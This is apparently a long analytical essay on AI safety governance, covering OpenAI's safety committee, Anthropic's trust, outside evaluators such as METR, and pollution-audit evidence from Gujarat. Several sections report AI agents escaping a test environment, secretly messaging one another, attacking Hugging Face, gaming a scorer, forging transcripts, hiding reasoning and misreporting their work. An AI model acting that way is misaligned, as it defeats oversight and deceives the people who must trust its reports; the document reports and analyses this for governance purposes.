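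On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors pressed the board to take him back over the weekend, but it appointed a second interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

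No one legally overruled the board. But OpenAI's value depended mostly on its employees, who could leave, and on Microsoft, which supplied the computing power. Many employees also stood to lose money, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, he would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft with many of the same people, and the nonprofit board would have lost control of the technology it was there to oversee.

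The OpenAI board's failure to remove Altman shows more about how hard it is to dismiss a chief executive than about whether a board can enforce safety standards. The directors were not enforcing a safety rule, and a law firm hired by the new board later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety. The directors also explained their decision so little that employees had few reasons to side with them. A delay to one model is much easier for staff to accept than the loss of the person who runs the company, so a board that couldn't remove Altman might still be able to hold back a release.

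### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman among its members. The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's practices and recommended changes, and OpenAI reorganised it that September. According to The Decoder, the new chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members included Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The committee and the full board could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

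The committee became more important when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI had proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware objected. The company then agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Delaware's attorney general had standing because under state law that office represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Both states dropped their objections in October 2025 in return for a list of commitments.

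The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) describes the company's commitments in the most detail. OpenAI's safety and security committee belongs to the nonprofit rather than the new corporation. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the two entities must give the committee an effective right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. When directors decide such matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

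These terms partly answer the argument that companies can revise their own standards. OpenAI can loosen the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, but the committee can still refuse the release. In the earlier example, a developer spent $10 million to rewrite a clause and gained $100 million. With such a committee, the developer would also have to win over or replace its members, at a cost of D. The halt holds if D is more than $90 million, because overriding it would then lose the developer money.

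### Who chooses the committee

The size of D depends mostly on who can replace the members, and neither state's published terms specify who appoints or removes them. The only firm requirement is that the chair sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the corporation's. Kolter was the first chair under the agreements. The committee gets its authority from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, so that board presumably also picks the members and could narrow their powers.

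That would matter less if the nonprofit's board were independent of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates critical of the restructuring, found that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Altman sat on both boards. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

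The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add at least one more director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board and the committee, and he appears to fill that place. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. So the board has been willing to appoint someone openly worried about what the company is doing. Still, two directors without a seat on the corporation's board cannot outvote the rest.

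### What the attorneys general can see and do

California's attorney general gets a copy of the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval. Senior people from the corporation must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review those transactions at the nonprofit's expense and can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

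This lets the attorneys general protect the company's governance structure, but not halt a model or choose a committee member. If the committee approved a dangerous release, the state would probably have to argue in court that the directors had breached their duties or the agreement, and by then the model would be in use.

The structure is at least harder to change than a safety framework, because OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent. That protection may not last. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the deal if the structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

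### How the committee has used its power

Most of what the public knows comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays. He recalled no pushback. Not For Private Gain notes that nobody has published when these delays happened or why.

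This is evidence that the committee can affect a release date. By Kolter's account there was no dispute, so the episode doesn't show whether the committee could win one. Management may have agreed with both requests, or it may have given in because it knew the committee could insist.

The committee can also act only on what it knows. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's programs for monitoring its models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and the company learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation,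 but it is not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. Under the memorandum, the corporation must supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. But the board has to request this support, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

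### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. This is the best evidence so far that a developer's internal standards can stop a valuable product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, although it had become better at finishing difficult work. The decision came shortly before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has often shown new products.

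Both accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither account mentions the Safety and Security Committee or the nonprofit's board. The committee may have played a part in private, but on the published evidence, management applied its own standard to its own model.

That still counts against the strongest version of the argument from revisability, which says that a developer drops its standard whenever the standard becomes expensive. OpenAI could have lowered its standard but didn't. This may be partly because the model's faults were commercial as well as ethical. Customers who hand work to an AI agent don't want it to exceed its instructions and then misdescribe what it did, so OpenAI had less to gain from releasing this model than from releasing one that was dangerous to the public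 but pleasant to use.

OpenAI had also held back internal work that summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model and had paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a big run on 28 August under new requirements. The company was partly improvising, because its Preparedness Framework did not yet describe safeguards for a model with critical capabilities.

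### Whom Anthropic's trust elects

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company through the makeup of its board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which allows but does not require its directors to put the mission ahead of profit in some decisions. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company's main innovation was adding a trust that holds a special class of shares. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees, with backgrounds that include AI safety, national security and public policy, and that its rules insulate them from any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

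Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's stock market listing, gives the trust general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to persuade the directors it elected to dismiss the chief executive, or replace them with others who would.

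The trust's right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board does not guarantee that its directors will hold a majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October, four of which the trust could fill. One of those four was vacant, so the board had three directors elected by the trust and three who were not, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have given their directors a majority at any time by filling the vacant seat.

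The trust has only a small role in decisions about particular models. Some of Anthropic's Risk Reports need its approval, and it can call for external reviews of them, but these rights come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend without the trust's consent. The trustees' protection against such an amendment is that they can replace most of the directors who would vote on it.

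### Who can change the trust

The trust agreement was private until Anthropic published it as an exhibit to the October filing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Before that, outsiders had to infer how the company might get rid of the trust. The certificate of incorporation that loops examined gave shareholders no way to override the trust, and converting the trust's special shares into ordinary ones required the trust's own consent, so the override had to be in the trust agreement. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement.

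With the listing, much of that power moves to the founders. The seven co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Employees get a separate class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

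If he is right, Anthropic has given a formal vote to much the same coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Whether this weakens the trust depends on the staff, who could help remove the trustees if they share a founder's impatience, or refuse if they are worried about a model. Staff who leave for a competitor lose their voting shares, Rijo notes, so the people with a vote will be those who have chosen to stay.

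Anthropic also has no agreement like the one between OpenAI and the attorneys general. Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purposes, and they are unlikely to sue over a model being released too early. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University professor, told Boston 25 News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

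### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They worried that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat on them, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that staff had found the models difficult or at times impossible to control in some tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit first.

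The sources were anonymous, and the views of two dozen people don't establish what thousands of their colleagues believe. Both companies replied that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, and it had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

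The models in the report were already in use, so the fact that they were unreleased is not necessarily good news about internal standards. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model had helped to prove results on hundreds of mathematical problems. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". A company that did so would keep much of the benefit of a powerful model, and some of the danger, without ever making the release decision that OpenAI's committee can block. The committee also oversees safety practices in development, but the agreements explicitly give it the power to stop only releases.

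### The functions these bodies hold

| Function | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Can demand safeguards beyond the framework | Advises on the policy |
| Revising it | No stated veto over changes to the framework | Advises, and elects most of the directors who approve changes |
| Checking compliance | Reviews safety practices, using what the company provides | Can demand an external review of a Risk Report |
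| Stopping a model | Can halt a release | Can withhold approval of some Risk Reports, otherwise acts through directors |
| Punishing a breach | No direct power, though the nonprofit's board can remove the corporation's directors | Can remove the directors it elects |

OpenAI's committee has the clearer power to stop a model, and Anthropic's trust has more control over who sits on its company's board. Neither meets the definition of independent enforcement, because OpenAI's board, which includes Altman, can probably replace the committee's members, and Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule the trust.

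Even if both bodies were strong, a record without open disputes would be hard to interpret. Executives who expect a veto won't propose the release, so an effective committee and a compliant one could both go years without an open dispute. Outsiders would need to know what management wanted before the committee met. For each of the two cases where the committee formally asked for a delay, OpenAI could publish management's recommendation, the committee's reasons and the length of the delay. It could do so in the yearly report on progress toward the mission that the agreements require the corporation to publish. The most convincing case would be one in which executives argued for a release in writing, the committee refused, the company held the model back, and the same people still had the same powers a year later. For the trust, the equivalent would be a refusal to approve a Risk Report that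 the chief executive had already signed, or the removal of a director over safety, without the founders and staff then voting to overrule it.

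## Outside evaluators who work by the developer's consent

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust learn most of what they know about a model from the company that built it. Third-party evaluators can give them, and the public, a second opinion. These organisations test models or safety practices, usually with access that the developer grants. METR is the best known. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, SecureBio tests what models know about biology, and Transluce studies how well the tests work. Of the five functions, evaluators perform only checking, and they can check only the companies that give them access.

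For years, even access by consent was informal. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its tests of unreleased models as informal pilots and said it had no formal access arrangements with any developer. By the end of 2026, it had staff working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. How much this adds to enforcement depends on the terms, which METR and the developers negotiate in private.

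### From access agreement to published report

The developer and the evaluator first agree on which model the evaluator will test, for how long, and what it must keep confidential. The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model, and sometimes to internal documents or the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The evaluator tests the model with questions and staged scenarios. Some tests measure dangerous skills, such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. The evaluator writes up the results, and the developer checks the draft for confidential information. Some evaluators then publish a full report on their own websites. In other cases the public sees only a few lines in the system card, the document that a developer releases with a new model.

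Developers can give evaluators very little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio got four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five, so it cut back what it tested. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the rush to the companies, which he said "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator rejects a developer's terms, it loses its access and the developer can still release the model.

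Good tests can also be expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that responsibly testing a model's ability to exploit serious unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws. This information can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it. When he raised this with a frontier developer, the developer suggested letting the model look for new flaws on the open internet.

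More time and money would not remove every difficulty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that evaluators can learn little from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Mallen still thinks the tests have produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat to pursue goals beyond their assigned task. A good evaluation can therefore reduce uncertainty about a model without proving that it is safe.

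### Money, staff and personal ties

The whole field is a few dozen organisations, according to Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for outside verification. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the donations.

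METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from the employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its tests. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. METR therefore still depends on the companies even though it refuses their money, because it can't evaluate their models without access.

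METR also has close personal ties to AI developers. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board two months before OpenAI named METR as one of its assessors. METR has disclosed that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

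None of this shows that METR is lenient with anyone. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before turning to AI, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. An evaluator staffed entirely by people with no ties to the industry would be more independent but might well miss more problems.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

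METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, describes what METR learned about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and what it had to accept in return. The investigation is the best-documented case of such an exchange between an evaluator and a developer.

OpenAI chose the period under study, 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its infrastructure, and its response and plans for repairs. The inquiry therefore covered what the models did but not how well the company handled it, and a regulator would want to know both.

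METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI first invited them for two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Because of an error in the test, many had received hacking tasks that were impossible to complete, so they looked for a way to cheat the program that scored them. Within hours they could generate the code that was supposed to prove a successful hack,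 but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained it. They researched ways to forge or delete their records, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained forged passages, all of them small. Forgery is a problem for any outside inspector, because inspectors depend on such records. METR also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, because three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in the time they had.

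OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. The published version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had included the same kind of statement. Such a statement lets readers know whether anything important is missing, though they have to take the evaluator's word for it.

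OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote they admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, although they stood by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI could have this influence without threatening anyone because, like any other developer, it could refuse access next time.

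METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, gets by law. OpenAI did disclose far more than it had to, and the public learned things it would otherwise not know. But a company with something worse to hide could have declined the inquiry, so voluntary investigations may reveal less about the companies we should worry about most.

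METR has asked for stronger terms in future. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

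### The promises of September 2026

The attack made outside evaluation a public issue. In September, in an essay calling for slower development of advanced models, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators, staff of an outside organisation who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that he wanted them to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

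OpenAI soon published more detail. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four priority areas and seven principles. Under the principles, OpenAI and the assessors agree on scope and access in advance, and the assessors disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their own findings. OpenAI can protect sensitive information and gets time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

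In mid-September, Anthropic announced Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The two sides had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, a possible conflict of interest that neither company's press release mentioned, according to NPR.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

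1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This includes dangers from hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

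The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It doesn't specify who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, which tests to run or whether anyone must publish the results. The controls only have to be "robust", so an auditor could report that they seemed strong but would have no specific standard for failing them. The signatories wrote that it might make sense over time to turn these steps into law.

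### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the accord?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the accord may be enforceable even though it is voluntary. Because the companies made their commitments in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish any that broke them. The companies could still choose how to comply.

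This would work best against a plain falsehood. If a company claimed that an outsider had audited its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC could compare the claim with the facts. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a company that hired an auditor, passed a superficial review and kept weak controls, because it would have to show that the controls were not "robust". Cato itself asks who would decide that, and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action.

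A signatory could also announce that it no longer intended to follow the accord. The FTC might still pursue the company for misleading people earlier, but the company would have no current promise to break. A new developer that never signed would have made no promise.

Much would also depend on the administration. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", which suggests little interest in suing them. Cato worries instead that officials could impose sanctions with little justification because nobody has defined their powers. Both outcomes are possible because the accord doesn't define a breach. The FTC's power is therefore useful for deterring lies about audits, but it is a poor substitute for a standard.

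### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CNBC that they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

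The three dispute this. Korbak and Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to the Associated Press, Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI rejected that account and said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

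It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and an employee can mishandle them while trying to help an evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate in every detail, an employee who wonders whether to mention something odd to METR has to guess whether the company will later call it a breach. Saying nothing carries no such risk, so cautious employees will say less.

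That matters because evaluators often don't know what to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". Even if a developer hands over every document an evaluator requests, the evaluator may miss an important one if nobody feels able to mention it. In September, evaluators had published minimum conditions for their work, including broad access, control of their own findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton. Five days after OpenAI announced the dismissals, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

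### The contracts that followed

The terms under negotiation were less generous than the September pledges. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. A contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and forbidding anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

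The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that limit who sees what, yet in August METR reported two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But the facts a company most wants to hide, such as how it trained a model, can be the ones that bear on the risk.

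Anthropic said Reuters' account did not fit all its discussions, and by 8 October its talks with some evaluators had progressed. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced terms for METR that come close to what Amodei had promised. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

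| Term | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Varies with the study; can include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information much as they would with a colleague, within the same limits | Apollo may talk freely only to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
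| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Disclosing redactions | METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hid | Assessors may disclose whether OpenAI made major redactions |

Anthropic gives its best terms only to METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic says the lowest tier gives new evaluators time to learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. It will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review. An evaluator hoping to move to a higher tier has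 a reason not to upset Anthropic, which makes that decision, though Anthropic may have good reasons for starting slowly.

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. The comparison fits METR's access, such as desks and laptops, better than its authority. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, who report to an agency that can give the bank orders.

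OpenAI's scheme drew more criticism. Von Arx objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and request official statements about things they have learned informally.

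The work is substantial. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will also publish its findings, which are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

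Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and pointed out that the programme was voluntary, but argued that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting the White House accord and, he noted, did not mention the earlier promise. The accord is far easier to satisfy because it asks only for an independent evaluator. OpenAI was therefore able to start measuring itself against a weaker commitment without revising Altman's promise.

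### When the findings are bad

Evaluators do publish unflattering results. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and later joined a Redwood researcher to do the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. A developer can welcome such findings because it can fix the flaws.

It is harder for a developer to welcome a finding that its safety argument is inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* publicly concluded that Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR had read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is good evidence that an unpaid evaluator with deep access will contradict the developer that granted it, but Anthropic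 remained free to disagree and carry on.

A developer can also suspend the testing. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after disclosing on 30 July that its models had caused incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. It later resumed them and, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. This was a sensible precaution, since the incidents had happened in outside organisations' test environments, but a company could also suspend tests to avoid an awkward result.

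Even blocking a release might come too late to prevent harm. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. METR's new assessment at OpenAI covers models that are still in training. If METR finds something alarming, it can warn OpenAI and later the public, but only OpenAI can stop the training run.

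## What happens when the inspected company picks and pays the inspector

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can evaluate a model only if the developer gives it access. In other industries, companies have chosen their own inspectors for decades, and have usually paid them too. Researchers have measured the effects in Indian factories and American finance, and two plane crashes led to official inquiries into a similar arrangement at Boeing.

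### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat is an industrial state in western India, where a public regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with official inspections, ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified audit firm. The auditors spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

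As safeguards, the court limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify firms that filed false reports. Even so, everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile mill cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator barely read the reports because it didn't believe them. Industry then went to court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the regulator ignored the reports.

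Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
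2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

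Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in chimney smoke. The back-checkers found that 59% did. Some 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checkers' readings. Many auditors seem to have simply written down a number that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

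Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checkers did. The new rules reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still put far more particulate readings just under the limit than the back-checkers did. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so more honest firms joining the experiment can't explain the improvement.

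About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. The size of this effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

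The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings below 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. More honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear a penalty.

### Which of the changes mattered

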